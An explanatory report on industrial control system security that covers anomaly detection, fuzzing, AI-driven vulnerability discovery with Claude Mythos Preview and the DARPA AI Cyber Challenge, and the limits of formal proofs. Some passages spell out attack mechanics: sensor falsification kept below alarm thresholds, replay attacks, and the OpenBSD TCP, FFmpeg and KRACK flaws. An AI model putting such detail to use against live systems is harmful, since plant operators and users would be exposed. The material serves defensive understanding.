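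The panel found that many interacting causes, rather than any single one, led to the blackout. Voltage in Spain had become more variable from about nine in the morning. pv Europe's *Expert report identifies causes of Iberian blackout* describes how voltage fluctuations and oscillations later led generators to shut down, especially solar and wind plants. Generators disconnect to avoid damage when the voltage gets too high, but each disconnection can push the voltage higher and trigger more shutdowns. According to ECO News' *Without blaming anyone for the blackout, experts recommend improving monitoring* (2026), it was Europe's first blackout caused by overvoltage. Maturana and Blackburn (2026) report that the panel also cited the Iberian system's inability to control such events.

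Thousands of components had mostly followed their own settings, but together they behaved in a way that no European grid had before. Sudden disconnections across a whole country can easily look like sabotage in the first hours. An early verdict either way would have rested on little evidence, and wrongly accusing a foreign state could be dangerous. The remedies listed in ENTSO-E (2026) include better monitoring of the system's behaviour and closer data exchange between companies, both of which would also help to detect a real attack.

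### Comparing a plant with a model

Anomaly detection automates the search for discrepancies. A program uses a model of the plant's normal behaviour to predict the next readings, and raises an alarm if the real ones differ too much.

In the raw-water tank from the first section, the model can be a simple equation. If the inlet valve raises the level at a rate *f* and the pump lowers it at a rate *g*, the level after a time *t* should be

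*predicted level* = *present level* + (*f* − *g*) · *t*

The residual is the difference between the measured and predicted levels. If the pump is off and the inlet raises the water by 0.5 millimetres a second, the level should rise by 30 millimetres in a minute. If the sensor reports a rise of 18 millimetres, the residual is 12 millimetres, and a detector with a threshold of 5 millimetres raises an alarm.

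The alarm does not identify the cause, which could be a leak, a half-blocked inlet, a drifting sensor or an intruder who is falsifying the reading. An intruder could also make the reported level fall a further 4 millimetres below the true level every minute without ever crossing the threshold. After an hour, the reading would be 240 millimetres too low, enough to use up the 200-millimetre safety margin assumed earlier. Detectors therefore often add up successive residuals as well as checking each one.

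Abshari and Sridhar describe several ways to build the model. Engineers can write equations or fixed rules, such as "if the valve is open and the pump is off, the level must rise". They can instead train a machine-learning system to learn normal behaviour from recorded data, or use a hybrid method that also trains it to follow known physical laws. Learned models need less manual work, but operators may not be able to tell why one raised an alarm.

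Zhou, Sourav and colleagues (2025) try to combine the advantages of both in *SRLR*. Their method searches for formulas that connect a PLC's observed inputs and outputs, then turns them into rules, so an alarm can show which relationship no longer holds. This works when short equations describe the control logic, and the researchers exclude programs with dozens of conditional branches. They also assume that nobody has tampered with the sensor readings, which Stuxnet's recording would have violated.

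Replayed data is hard to detect because it was once genuine and obeys the laws of physics. Readings that repeated exactly every 21 seconds would be suspicious, since real sensors are always slightly noisy, but a longer recording would avoid this. Yilin Mo and Bruno Sinopoli proposed in 2009 that the controller add small random changes to its commands, because a recording would not show the plant's response to them. The method slightly disturbs the process, and it fails if the attacker can see the random changes and simulate the response.

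### Why false alarms outnumber real ones

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms if attacks are rare. Take an invented plant whose detector makes one check a minute, or 525,600 checks a year. Suppose that an intruder interferes with the process during 10 of those minutes, which is far more than most plants will ever experience. The detector notices 99 per cent of the interference and raises a false alarm in only 0.1 per cent of normal minutes. In a year it produces 9.9 real alarms on average and about 526 false ones, so the probability that any given alarm is real is

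9.9 / (9.9 + 526) ≈ 1.8 per cent

Staff would receive about ten false alarms a week. If each took two hours to investigate, the work would take up more than half of one engineer's working year, and most people would stop investigating after a few months. The table shows how changes to the detector affect the result.

| Detector | Real alarms a year | False alarms a year | Share of alarms that are real |
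|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 9.9 | 526 | 1.8% |
| Notices all interference | 10 | 526 | 1.9% |
| One-tenth of the false-alarm rate | 9.9 | 53 | 16% |
| Two independent detectors that must agree | 9.8 | 0.5 | 95% |

Detecting more attacks barely helps, because nearly all the alarms come from normal minutes. Requiring two detectors to agree helps greatly, but the last row holds only if their errors are unrelated. In practice, a rough pump start could easily trigger both.

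Results from test data can therefore mislead. In the test portion of a widely used data set from the SWaT water testbed, about 12 per cent of the records come from attacks. If the original detector performed equally well on data with that proportion of attacks, more than 99 per cent of its alarms would be real.

Abshari and Sridhar argue that an alarm about a leaking valve is useful even if there is no intruder, and that telling attacks from faults is often impractical while events are unfolding. They are right about the first response, since an overfilling tank needs attention whatever the cause. But intruders can remain if nobody returns to the question of cause later. They stayed at Petro Rabigh after the June incident, even though the safety system had detected the anomaly within minutes and made the plant safe.

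### Making a fault diagnosable

A fault is easier to explain if staff have a measurement that doesn't depend on the suspect equipment. A pressure gauge with its own display, outside the Siemens network, could have shown staff at Natanz that the recorded readings didn't match the real pressure. In 2003, the neighbouring company's telephone call gave operators independent evidence, but they gave more weight to the absence of alarms. A second screen that shows data from the same PLC isn't an independent check, because corrupted data from the PLC would appear on both screens.

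Logs have to survive both the intruder and the repair. The gateways in Poland lost theirs when the attackers reset them, and the processors from Petro Rabigh lost their memory when somebody disconnected the power. Stoll's printers kept his records out of the intruder's reach. A plant can do the same by sending copies of its logs to a separate machine. For applications that receive data from a safety system, the FBI recommends a one-way gateway, which lets information leave the system but stops commands from entering. Staff also need to copy a controller's memory before they switch it off, although this may delay a restart and many controllers offer no easy way to do it.

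Some useful records are simple and require no model of normal behaviour or statistical alarms. The FBI advises owners to display an alarm whenever a safety controller's key is in program mode, and to audit the physical keys regularly. Either measure could have revealed that some controllers at Petro Rabigh would accept new code.

A known-good copy of the control logic lets staff check whether the program in a PLC is still the one the engineers approved. They have to read the running program through a trusted computer, because Stuxnet altered what the usual workstation displayed. They also have to check the firmware beneath it. Triton changed the firmware in the controllers' memory, so a comparison limited to the control program could have missed it. Zhou, Sourav and colleagues report that vendors treat parts of the core PLC logic as their intellectual property and do not show them even to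 the operators, so some owners can't make a full comparison. These owners can still ask the vendor for a digital fingerprint of the approved code. A mismatch would show that something had changed, but only the vendor could explain what the change does.

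## Finding unknown behaviour by testing, and the delay before repair

Comparing a PLC's program with the approved copy shows whether somebody has changed it, but the approved copy may itself contain flaws. AI has recently made such flaws much easier to find, but repairing them is still slow, particularly in plants.

### How testers search for flaws

In code review, a person reads a program and looks for mistakes. Reviewers can notice that a program does the wrong thing even if it never crashes, but they work slowly, and programs can be long. The file-transfer program curl, which runs in cars, phones and televisions, has about 176,000 lines of code, according to *curl up 2026 summary* by its lead developer, Stenberg (2026). Reviewers can also misjudge a flaw whose effect depends on other software, as happened with the Apache web server's chunk-length flaw in 2002.

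Fuzzing means testing a program with very many generated inputs to provoke crashes or other faults. If the inputs are purely random, the program rejects most of them at its first check. A coverage-guided fuzzer gets further by building on its earlier attempts:

1. It takes an input from its collection, such as a valid message to a PLC, and changes it slightly, perhaps by flipping a bit or repeating a few bytes.
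2. It runs the program on the new input and records which parts of the code were active.
3. If the input reached code that no earlier input had reached, the fuzzer adds it to the collection.
4. It saves any input that crashes the program, then starts again.

Suppose a program accepts only messages that begin with four particular bytes, and checks those bytes one at a time. A random message passes about once in 4.3 billion attempts. A coverage-guided fuzzer keeps every message that gets one byte further, so it needs roughly 256 attempts per byte, or about 1,000 in total, plus the attempts it spends changing other parts of the message. It builds on partial success, much like the attacker who timed the password check. It can't do this if the program compares all four bytes at once.

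Many faults do not cause a crash, so memory checkers such as AddressSanitizer put forbidden zones around each block of memory and stop the program as soon as it touches one. A checker like this could have exposed Heartbleed, where the server kept running and sent back a normal-looking reply. But it detects only memory errors, so it would miss Log4Shell or a control program that closes a valve too late. To test whether a tank will overflow, engineers have to specify the tank's safe water level and connect the program to a simulation of the water.

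Fuzzing a real PLC is also slow. At one message per 10-millisecond scan cycle, five million messages take about 14 hours, and each crash adds time for a restart. Testers need a spare controller, because fuzzing one that is treating water is unsafe.

### What a clean test result is worth

Suppose a program fails on a fraction *p* of all inputs, and testers choose *n* inputs independently and at random. The probability that every test passes is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 per cent and solving for *p* gives

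*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3 / *n*

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. After *n* tests without a failure, the testers can say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. Five million clean tests put it below 6 in 10 million.

Even in ordinary use, a device that receives one message a second handles about 31.5 million a year, so a failure rate of 6 in 10 million would mean about 19 failures a year. The calculation also assumes that the test messages resemble the real ones.

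The bound means very little against an attacker, who chooses the input and needs only one that fails. If a single value of a 32-bit number triggers a flaw, the failure rate is 1 in 4.3 billion, far below the bound. Five million random tests would have a 0.12 per cent chance of finding that value, but an attacker who has studied the code can send it at the first attempt. Testers would need almost 13 billion random tests for a 95 per cent chance of finding it, which would take more than four years on the PLC described above.

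Coverage-guided fuzzing usually does better than random testing, but the formula does not apply to it because each input depends on earlier ones. This makes it hard to estimate a failure rate from a week of fuzzing that finds no failures.

### The AI Cyber Challenge

A tool that can analyse what a program is meant to do could look for the dangerous value directly. DARPA, a US defence research agency, tested this in its AI Cyber Challenge, in which seven finalist teams built systems to find and repair flaws without human help. For the final, in August 2025, the organisers planted 63 flaws in real open-source software. Together, the systems found 54 of them and patched 43, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). At the semi-final a year earlier, teams had found 37 per cent of the planted flaws and patched 25 per cent.

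The systems also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* lists 11 patches for those in Java programs but none for the six in C, a common language for software inside controllers.

DARPA's advertised cost of $152 is per successful submission, and the systems could make several successful submissions for the same flaw. The total spending of $359,000 works out to about $5,000 for each of the 72 different flaws. This is still cheap, especially since it includes seven teams duplicating one another's work.

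Two of the three winning teams combined AI with fuzzing, while the third relied mostly on language models, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *#DEFCON*. By March 2026, the finalists had found another 83 vulnerabilities in more than 30 pieces of software, Cybersecurity Dive reports. Unlike the contest, that search gave no way to count the flaws the systems had missed.

### Two old flaws that tests had missed

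In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose language model that is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic also started Project Glasswing, which gave selected companies and open-source developers early access to the model so they could repair their own software.

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) describes how Anthropic used the model to search open-source projects for vulnerabilities. Each copy of the model received a program, its source code and a short request to find a vulnerability. The model first ranked the program's files by how likely they were to contain interesting bugs, and different copies started on different files. Each copy read the code, guessed where a flaw might be and ran the program to check, repeating this until it gave up or could demonstrate a flaw.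 Another copy then judged whether the reported flaw was real and important.

One of the flaws they found had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. It concerned TCP, the protocol behind most internet connections, which numbers the bytes it sends. The receiver reports which ranges have arrived, and the sender keeps a list of the remaining gaps. The flaw worked as follows:

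1. OpenBSD checked that the end of a reported range was plausible, but not the start. On its own, this was normally harmless.
2. A single report could close the only gap, which emptied the list, and also add a new gap at the end. OpenBSD then tried to attach the new gap to an entry that no longer existed, and the computer crashed.
3. For both to happen, the start of the range had to be no higher than the start of the gap and yet higher than every byte acknowledged so far. This looks impossible.
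4. But the byte numbers have 32 bits and wrap round to zero, and OpenBSD compared two of them by checking whether their difference was negative. A start about two billion bytes away made the subtraction overflow in both comparisons, so OpenBSD accepted both conditions.

A flaw in OpenBSD let anyone who could reach a machine over TCP crash it. The test run that found the flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would find it. The full set of about 1,000 runs on OpenBSD cost under $20,000 and produced several dozen other findings.

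The other flaw was in FFmpeg, a widely used video library. Automated tools had executed the faulty line five million times without detecting a problem, according to MacStories' *Claude Mythos Preview Will Only Secure Part of the Internet*. FFmpeg divides each frame into slices and keeps a table of which slice each block of pixels belongs to. The number 65,535 in the table means "no slice yet". Slices are numbered from zero, so in a frame with 65,536 slices, the last one is also numbered 65,535. FFmpeg then treats an empty position as part of that slice and writes outside its memory.

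Real videos have only a handful of slices per frame. Adding more slices also does little to help a fuzzer that looks for new code, because the 65,536th slice runs much the same code as the second. This is probably why so many tests missed the flaw, although Carlini and colleagues do not test that explanation. They do not consider the flaw critical and think it would be hard to exploit.

AddressSanitizer confirmed the memory errors the model found, so the researchers did not have to trust the model's judgement. When they used an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, to look for bugs in Firefox, all 112 reports they sent to Firefox's developers were correct. No equally simple check can confirm a logical mistake, such as a missing permission check or an unsafe valve command.

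### How many of the findings are real

Anthropic keeps a public count of the flaws its models find in open-source software. The May figures below come from Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) and a mailing-list post on Openwall (2026), and the November figures come from the company's dashboard (Anthropic, 2026).

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate flaws | 23,019 | 37,966 |
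| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Patched, as a share of those reported | 6% | 12% |

By November, outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of the candidates and judged 94.2 per cent valid. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that this percentage includes duplicates and bugs that the maintainers do not intend to fix. Anthropic had also sent maintainers 3,225 of the 5,087 reports without an outside check, so some may be wrong. The 629 patches are better evidence, though patches appear late and Anthropic may not know about all of them.

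The model seems to overestimate severity. In April, Carlini and colleagues reported that human reviewers had agreed exactly with its rating in 89 per cent of 198 cases. But a month later, reviewers had examined 1,752 flaws that it had rated high or critical and confirmed that rating for only 62.4 per cent. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared findings that both Claude and the software's maintainers had rated. Claude rated 91.5 per cent of them high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3 per cent that way. Maintainers know best how people use their software, although they may be inclined to play down its flaws.

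Garrity, whose employer sells information about vulnerabilities, found as well that Anthropic's dashboard claimed 421 patched flaws when its detailed ledger showed only 202.

Stenberg's experience with curl shows how much a maintainer's review can change a report's findings. In May 2026, he received a Mythos report that listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After several hours, curl's security team accepted one, with low severity. Of the others, three were false alarms about documented behaviour and one was an ordinary bug. Stenberg concluded that the excitement about Mythos had been mainly marketing. But he wrote that AI tools in general find flaws far better than older code analysers, and that several such tools had led to 200 to 300 fixes in curl over 8 to 10 months.

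In a single Firefox release, Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities that Mythos had identified. The official advisory for that release lists only 41 entries and credits Claude with three, according to Digital Citizen's *Claude Mythos Found 271 Vulnerabilities in Firefox*. One entry can cover several bugs, so the numbers do not necessarily conflict, but it is unclear how important most of the 271 were.

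Schneier (2026) objected in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that Anthropic had withheld details and that almost none of the flaws had been patched. He also denied that Mythos was better than other models. Anthropic has since published more details and the number of patches has grown, which answers part of this criticism. The wider claim that AI finds real flaws cheaply does not depend on Mythos being the best model. DARPA's contest and Stenberg, who is otherwise a sceptic, both support it.

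Few of these results concern OT directly, because most of the published findings are in open-source software for ordinary computers. However, Anthropic's list includes a serious memory flaw in open62541, a library for OPC UA, which industrial devices use to exchange data. When a manufacturer builds such a library into its equipment, the equipment has the flaw too.

### From a reported flaw to a repaired plant

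Before a maintainer can fix a flaw, somebody has to check the report. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) notes that a plausible but wrong AI report takes almost no effort to produce but a lot to investigate. By May 2026, curl was receiving more than one security report a day, four to five times the rate of 2024. Most were now detailed and of high quality, so the team could not ignore them, and Stenberg was spending almost all his working time on them. In July, curl's maintainers stopped accepting vulnerability reports for a month so they could recover.

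People who find a flaw usually keep it private for 90 days or, if a patch appears sooner, until about 45 days after the patch. According to Anthropic, maintainers took an average of two weeks to patch a high or critical flaw found by Mythos. The true average is probably longer, because this figure can include only finished patches, and maintainers had by then patched 75 of the 530 such flaws that Anthropic had reported. Some maintainers asked the company to slow down. The systems in DARPA's contest needed an average of 45 minutes per patch, but they did not have to support the patch for years or persuade a maintainer to accept it.

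The patch then has to reach users through a new release, and curl's version 8.22.0 came out 70 days after the previous one. Other organisations also take time to adopt a fix. When curl's next release was already in testing, Debian's *CVE-2026-18924* listed a curl flaw as fixed in the newest versions of Debian Linux but still present in two older ones.

Software inside another product is harder to repair. *All posts by Daniel Stenberg* (Stenberg, 2026) describes a meeting between Stenberg and a very large US power infrastructure company. The company's scanner had found an old copy of curl's library, with several known vulnerabilities, in a Windows system folder. The company asked Stenberg to update the file, but he could not, because thousands of applications install their own copy of the library. Only whoever built a copy can safely replace it, since the wrong version would probably crash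 the application. A patch existed, but the company did not know which supplier to ask for it, so Stenberg advised it to find out which program used the file.

For a controller, the manufacturer must first add the patch to its firmware, and then the plant must test it and wait for an outage, as described earlier. This last stage is the least well measured. POWER, a trade magazine for the electricity industry, puts the delay between discovery and installation at "months or years" and attributes it to planned outages, vendor coordination and regulatory approval, but cites no data.

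A rough calculation shows that such a delay is plausible. A manufacturer might need 60 days to prepare new firmware, and a plant might stop for maintenance once a year. If the firmware could arrive at any time of year, it would wait six months on average for the next stop, so the plant would install the fix about 240 days after the library's maintainers published theirs. If the finder published the details after 45 days, attackers could read about the flaw for more than six months while the plant was still vulnerable.

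### Whether cheap discovery helps defenders or attackers

Carlini and colleagues expect AI to favour defenders in the long run. Fuzzers became a standard tool for securing software, despite early fears that they would mainly help attackers. Developers can search their code before they release it, and a single repair protects every user who installs it. Bobby Holley, Mozilla's chief technology officer for Firefox, went further, arguing that the defects are "finite" and that defenders can finally find them all, according to The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic's Mythos*.

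Curl's later history makes this hard to accept, at least for now. *Curl Fixes a 25-Year-Old Bug in Its Largest CVE Release Yet* (Paganini, 2026) reports that in June 2026, soon after Mythos had found one vulnerability, curl released fixes for 18. One of the flaws was 25 years old, so it was already in the code when Mythos scanned it. The next release fixed nine more, and Stenberg announced another 22 for October, including one of high severity. The number of flaws in curl may be finite, but one nearly clean scan was very weak evidence of how many there were.

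Carlini and colleagues also accept that attackers may gain in the short term. Mythos can start from a published patch, work out which flaw it repairs and write an exploit, which used to take a skilled researcher days or weeks. In one test, they asked models to exploit flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine that Mozilla had since patched. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos produced 181 working exploits. Anthropic also reports that Mythos was the first model to complete both of the UK AI Security Institute's simulated multistep attacks, a clear advance on the March results described earlier.

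Attackers do not have to wait for a maintenance outage, but faster exploit writing affects some owners more than others. Suppose writing an exploit from a patch once took 14 days and now takes one. A browser that installs updates within a week used to be patched before the exploit existed, and is now exposed for up to six days. The controller in the earlier example, which went 240 days without the patch, was already exposed for 226 of them and is now exposed for 239. For plants that are slow to patch, the greater change is probably in the number of known flaws and the number of people who can exploit them.

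Leo Simonovich of Siemens Energy, writing in POWER, expects many suppliers to concentrate on current versions of their products because they cannot afford to repair every old one. That would leave owners with a glut of unsupported software and firmware. He recommends firewalls, separate network segments and lists of permitted programs, which can limit the damage from flaws that suppliers will not repair. His company sells such services, but the advice is sound for any owner who cannot patch.

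The dispute partly depends on how often different people find the same flaw. If this is rare, an unreported flaw may stay secret for years, and repairing one takes little away from attackers, who can find others. Frequent rediscovery makes each repair more likely to remove a flaw attackers already have, but it also makes each delay more dangerous. Garrity counted 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them, and VulnCheck describes an OpenSSL flaw that the security company AISLE had found and fixed well before Anthropic's report. These cases show that different people sometimes find the same flaw, but neither source gives the rate.

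Researchers could estimate it by having two teams search the same program separately. If one team finds 60 flaws, the other finds 50, and 30 are the same, the second team has found half of the first team's flaws. If it has also found about half of all the flaws, the total is

60 × 50 / 30 = 100

and about 20 remain undiscovered. With only three flaws in common, the estimate would be 1,000, and Holley's hope of finding them all would look remote. The true total is probably higher than the estimate, because both teams tend to find the easy flaws.

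For plants, installation times may matter more, since the attackers now targeting Siemens controllers use known flaws. Better discovery tools help a water works only if it installs the resulting patches before attackers reach its equipment. A regulator could measure the delay by asking utilities when the manufacturer released each security patch and when the plant installed it.

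## What a proof of correctness covers and where it stops

A water works that needs 240 days to install a patch would gain most from software with fewer flaws. Formal verification tries to provide this through a machine-checked proof that a program meets its specification under stated assumptions. A test covers one input, while a proof covers every input the specification allows, including the single dangerous value in 4.3 billion that random testing would almost certainly miss. Researchers have found very few flaws in the proved parts of programs, but many in the unproved parts, the assumptions and the specifications.

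### Proving a small function

Matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts, sometimes cut off part of a histogram because it worked out the chart's edges from a simplified set of points. Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Proof*, rewrote the corrected function in Lean, a programming language in which people can also write mathematical proofs for a computer to check. The function finds the smallest box around a list of points. If there is at least one point, the specification makes two demands:

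- Every point lies inside the box or on its edge.
- Each of the four sides touches at least one point.

Without the second demand, a function that returned a box ten times too large would also be "correct".

The function starts with a box around the first point and then examines the others in turn. If a point lies to the left of the box, the function moves the box's left side to that point. A proof can show that, after each step, no point examined so far lies to the left of that side and at least one lies on it.

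1. After the first point, the statement is true because the side passes through that point.
2. If the next point is not further left, the side stays where it is and the statement still holds.
3. If the next point is further left, the side moves to it. The new point now lies on the side, and all the earlier points lie to its right.
4. After the last point, the statement covers the whole list, which is what the specification demands of the left side.

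The argument works for any number of points in any position. Lean's kernel, the small program that checks proofs, goes through every step and rejects the proof if any step does not follow.

The function gets its points from another function, which Ma and colleagues did not prove correct. They assumed that it returns every point, in order, when simplification is off, and they tested this assumption on generated inputs. The proof is also about the Lean function rather than the Python code that draws charts. To compare the two, an AI agent translates the Lean function back into Python and runs the translation and the original code on at least 100,000 inputs. Ma and colleagues call this translation the weakest link in their guarantee. The Lean function also uses exact fractions, whereas Python's floating-point numbers include a special "not a number" value that the proof does not cover.

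Every proof also assumes that the hardware, compiler, runtime and proof checker are correct. These make up its trusted base. The runtime is the support code a program uses while it runs, for example to reserve memory.

Proof tools differ in how much they automate. Lean, Isabelle and Coq can express almost any mathematical statement, but a person usually has to guide the proof. Dafny and Verus pass most steps to an automatic solver, which handles a simpler kind of logic and sometimes fails to find an answer. Such a solver can still be very practical. Amazon's cloud service runs one a billion times a day to check the security rules for stored files, according to Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*.

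### The seL4 kernel and the HACMS vehicles

In 2009, Gerwin Klein and colleagues in Australia announced that they had proved the correctness of seL4, a microkernel. A microkernel is the small core of an operating system that controls which programs can use which memory and devices. According to *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026), the proof shows that the entire C implementation matches a formal specification, which rules out crashes and undefined behaviour.

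The kernel had about 8,700 lines of C, and its proof had about 200,000 lines. Designing and writing the kernel took 2.2 person-years. The proof took about 20, though nine of those went into tools that other projects could reuse. Klein and colleagues estimated that a second kernel of the same type would take eight person-years in total. Testing had already found 16 defects in the C code, and the proof work found another 144.

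The 2009 proof assumed that the C compiler, the hardware, the start-up code and 600 lines of assembly code were correct. The team later checked the compiled program against the C code for some processors, so the compiler no longer has to be trusted on those processors. The proof does not cover how long operations take, so it cannot rule out timing leaks such as Spectre.

DARPA tried seL4 in vehicles under its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS), which began in 2012. Professional hackers first took over an ordinary quadcopter without much trouble. Researchers then rebuilt its software, partly from proved components, and the hackers could not break in even with six weeks and the full source code. Boeing then put seL4 in Little Bird, an unmanned helicopter, to separate the flight controls from less trustworthy software. In a 2015 test, the hackers started with control of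 the section that ran the camera. They could crash that section but could not reach the flight controls.

Nobody had proved the whole helicopter correct, but the proved kernel kept the helicopter's parts separate, so flaws in the camera software did little harm. A PLC manufacturer could use the same design to isolate a web interface from the program that moves the valves. However, the hackers' failure is only a test result from one team with a deadline. A proof about the kernel also doesn't stop radio jamming or an intruder with an operator's password.

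### Flaws in unproved parts

CompCert, a C compiler by Xavier Leroy and colleagues in France, comes with a proof that the machine code it produces behaves like the original program. In 2011, Xuejun Yang and colleagues at the University of Utah reported how it compared with ordinary compilers. They used their tool, Csmith, to generate random C programs, then translated each one with several compilers and compared the outputs of the resulting programs. If the outputs differed, at least one compiler had a bug.

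In three years, Csmith found more than 325 compiler bugs, many of them in the popular compilers GCC and LLVM. The bugs it found in CompCert were all outside the proof. Most were in the front end, which prepared programs for the proved stages. Another came from CompCert's formal description of a PowerPC processor, which omitted a limit on the size of a number inside an instruction. Csmith found no mistakes in the proved stages in six years of processor time, although it found mistakes in the equivalent stages of every other compiler it tested. Leroy then extended the proof to some of the steps in the front end.

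A more recent case is lean-zip, a version of the zlib compression library that AI agents wrote in Lean and proved correct. One of its main theorems concerns any data smaller than one gigabyte:

*decompress*(*compress*(*data*)) = *data*

This theorem would hold even for a program that left the data uncompressed, so lean-zip has further theorems about the compression method. The equation also covers only files that lean-zip itself compressed, whereas an attacker would send a file that no correct compressor had produced.

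*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how a researcher had a Claude agent look for flaws in lean-zip over a weekend in April 2026. The researcher first removed the theorems and documentation, because the agent might have given up if it learned that the code was "correct". The agent ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours and found no memory error in the proved code in almost 106 million runs.

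They did find a way to crash the program through the part that opens ZIP archives, about which nothing had been proved. A ZIP file records the size of its compressed contents. The agent built a 156-byte file with a recorded size of several exabytes, and lean-zip crashed trying to reserve that much memory. The ordinary unzip program first checks the recorded size against the file's real size. OpenSSL's developers had made a similar mistake with Heartbleed, when their code used the length stated in a message without checking it.

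The clean result for the proved code is weaker evidence for the value of proofs than it seems, because Lean is memory-safe and would have prevented most memory errors in lean-zip even without any proofs.

### Flaws beneath the proof

The same unchecked size also revealed a flaw in Lean itself. To store *n* bytes, Lean's runtime reserves *n* + 24, because it needs 24 bytes for its own records. The largest number that fits in 64 bits is 2⁶⁴ − 1. If a file claims to be that large, the sum is

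24 + (2⁶⁴ − 1) = 2⁶⁴ + 23

which wraps round to 23. The runtime then reserves 23 bytes and lets the program read far more data into them. The overflow affected every version of Lean up to that time, and therefore potentially any Lean program that lets an outsider choose such a size, however good its proofs.

A flaw from September 2026 was closer to the proof checker. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* describes a function that extracts part of a text string. If the function was asked for one byte at an astronomically high position, its logical definition in Lean gave an empty string, but its compiled code returned the whole original string. Lean could therefore "prove" that an empty string equals a non-empty one. Any statement follows from a contradiction, so the company wrote a few lines that appeared to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, which had taken mathematicians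 more than 350 years to prove.

The trick needs an optional command, *native_decide*, which settles a step by running compiled code instead of having Lean's kernel check it, so the kernel was not at fault. A proof that uses the command also relies on the compiler being correct, and Lean lists this as an extra assumption when a user asks what the proof depends on. Lean's developers merged a fix for the memory error in about three hours and corrected the remaining mismatch within five days.

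Several groups have written independent kernels for Lean, and differences between their results can reveal a bug that running any one kernel alone would not, according to slides from Lean's developers. In this case, a second kernel would have helped only if it rejected the extra assumption. A buyer of proved software therefore has to read the list of assumptions as well as the theorem.

### A proof of the wrong property

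Wi-Fi's WPA2 security standard had a proof too. In 2005, Changhua He and colleagues at Stanford proved that its four-message handshake keeps the encryption key secret and that both devices can be sure whom they are talking to. Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens of KU Leuven nevertheless broke the encryption in 2017, without contradicting either result. Their attack, KRACK, works as follows:

1. A laptop receives the third message of the handshake, installs the new key and sets a packet counter to its starting value. The key and the counter together produce a stream of bits, *k*, which hides the data.
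2. The attacker, who is within radio range and relays the traffic, blocks the laptop's reply.
3. The access point assumes that its message got lost and sends it again, as the standard requires.
4. The laptop installs the same key a second time and resets the counter, so it uses the same stream *k* for new data.

Wi-Fi encrypts a message *p* by combining it with the stream bit by bit, an operation written ⊕ that cancels out if someone applies it twice. For two messages with the same stream,

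*c*₁ ⊕ *c*₂ = (*p*₁ ⊕ *k*) ⊕ (*p*₂ ⊕ *k*) = *p*₁ ⊕ *p*₂

An attacker who can guess one message, such as a standard web request, can therefore calculate the other without learning the key. Some Android and Linux devices were even more vulnerable because they installed an all-zero key.

The proof did not specify when a device installs its key, or that it should do so only once. To fix the problem, manufacturers only had to make devices ignore the repeated installation. But a better proof checker would not have revealed the problem, because the proof contained no mistake.

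### Sixteen bugs in three proved systems

Pedro Fonseca and colleagues at the University of Washington looked for such gaps systematically in a 2017 study of IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research systems in which several computers keep shared data consistent. All three had machine-checked proofs. By reading the code and testing it, the researchers found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or returned wrong results.

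| Where the bug was | Number |
|---|---|
| Code that connects the proved part to the operating system and network | 11 |
| Specification | 3 |
| Verification tools | 2 |
| Proved protocol | 0 |

Such protocols are hard to get right, so the zero in the last row is impressive. Three systems are a small sample, and research prototypes are probably less polished than commercial products, but the pattern resembles CompCert's and lean-zip's and gives testers an obvious place to start. Fonseca and colleagues built a testing tool that focused on these boundaries and could detect 13 of the 16 bugs automatically.

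### How AI has changed the cost of proof

Most manufacturers would not spend twenty person-years verifying 8,700 lines of code for a controller. Until recently, automatic provers did little to reduce that work. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) reports that they proved about 12 to 48 per cent of the theorems they attempted.

*A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) tested whether general-purpose language models could take a formal specification and write both a program and a proof that the program meets it. Models succeeded far more often in Dafny than in Lean. On the easier task of proving existing Dafny programs correct, the success rate rose from 68 to 96 per cent in a year.

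Two newer benchmarks use Lean. CLEVER also requires a model to write the specification from an English description. In results reported in 2025, the best systems completed only one of its 161 tasks. Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026), in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, repeated the test with newer AI agents, which completed 59. Ye, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Vero*, gave agents the larger task of writing 43 programs, each made up of several connected modules, and proving them correct.

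| Benchmark | Language | What the AI had to write | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bursuc and colleagues | Dafny | Program and proof | 82% |
| Bursuc and colleagues | Verus | Program and proof | 44% |
| Bursuc and colleagues | Lean | Program and proof | 27% |
| CLEVER, first evaluation | Lean | Specification, program and proof | 1 of 161 |
| CLEVER, Sosso and colleagues | Lean | Specification, program and proof | 59 of 161 |
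| Vero | Lean | Several modules and their proofs | 27 of 43 |

The rows are not directly comparable, because Bursuc and colleagues used different collections of tasks for the three languages and deliberately kept some with faulty specifications. The 59 successes on CLEVER understate what the agents can do, because many of the benchmark's specifications were wrong. The best agent completed 96.2 per cent of the tasks without such faults.

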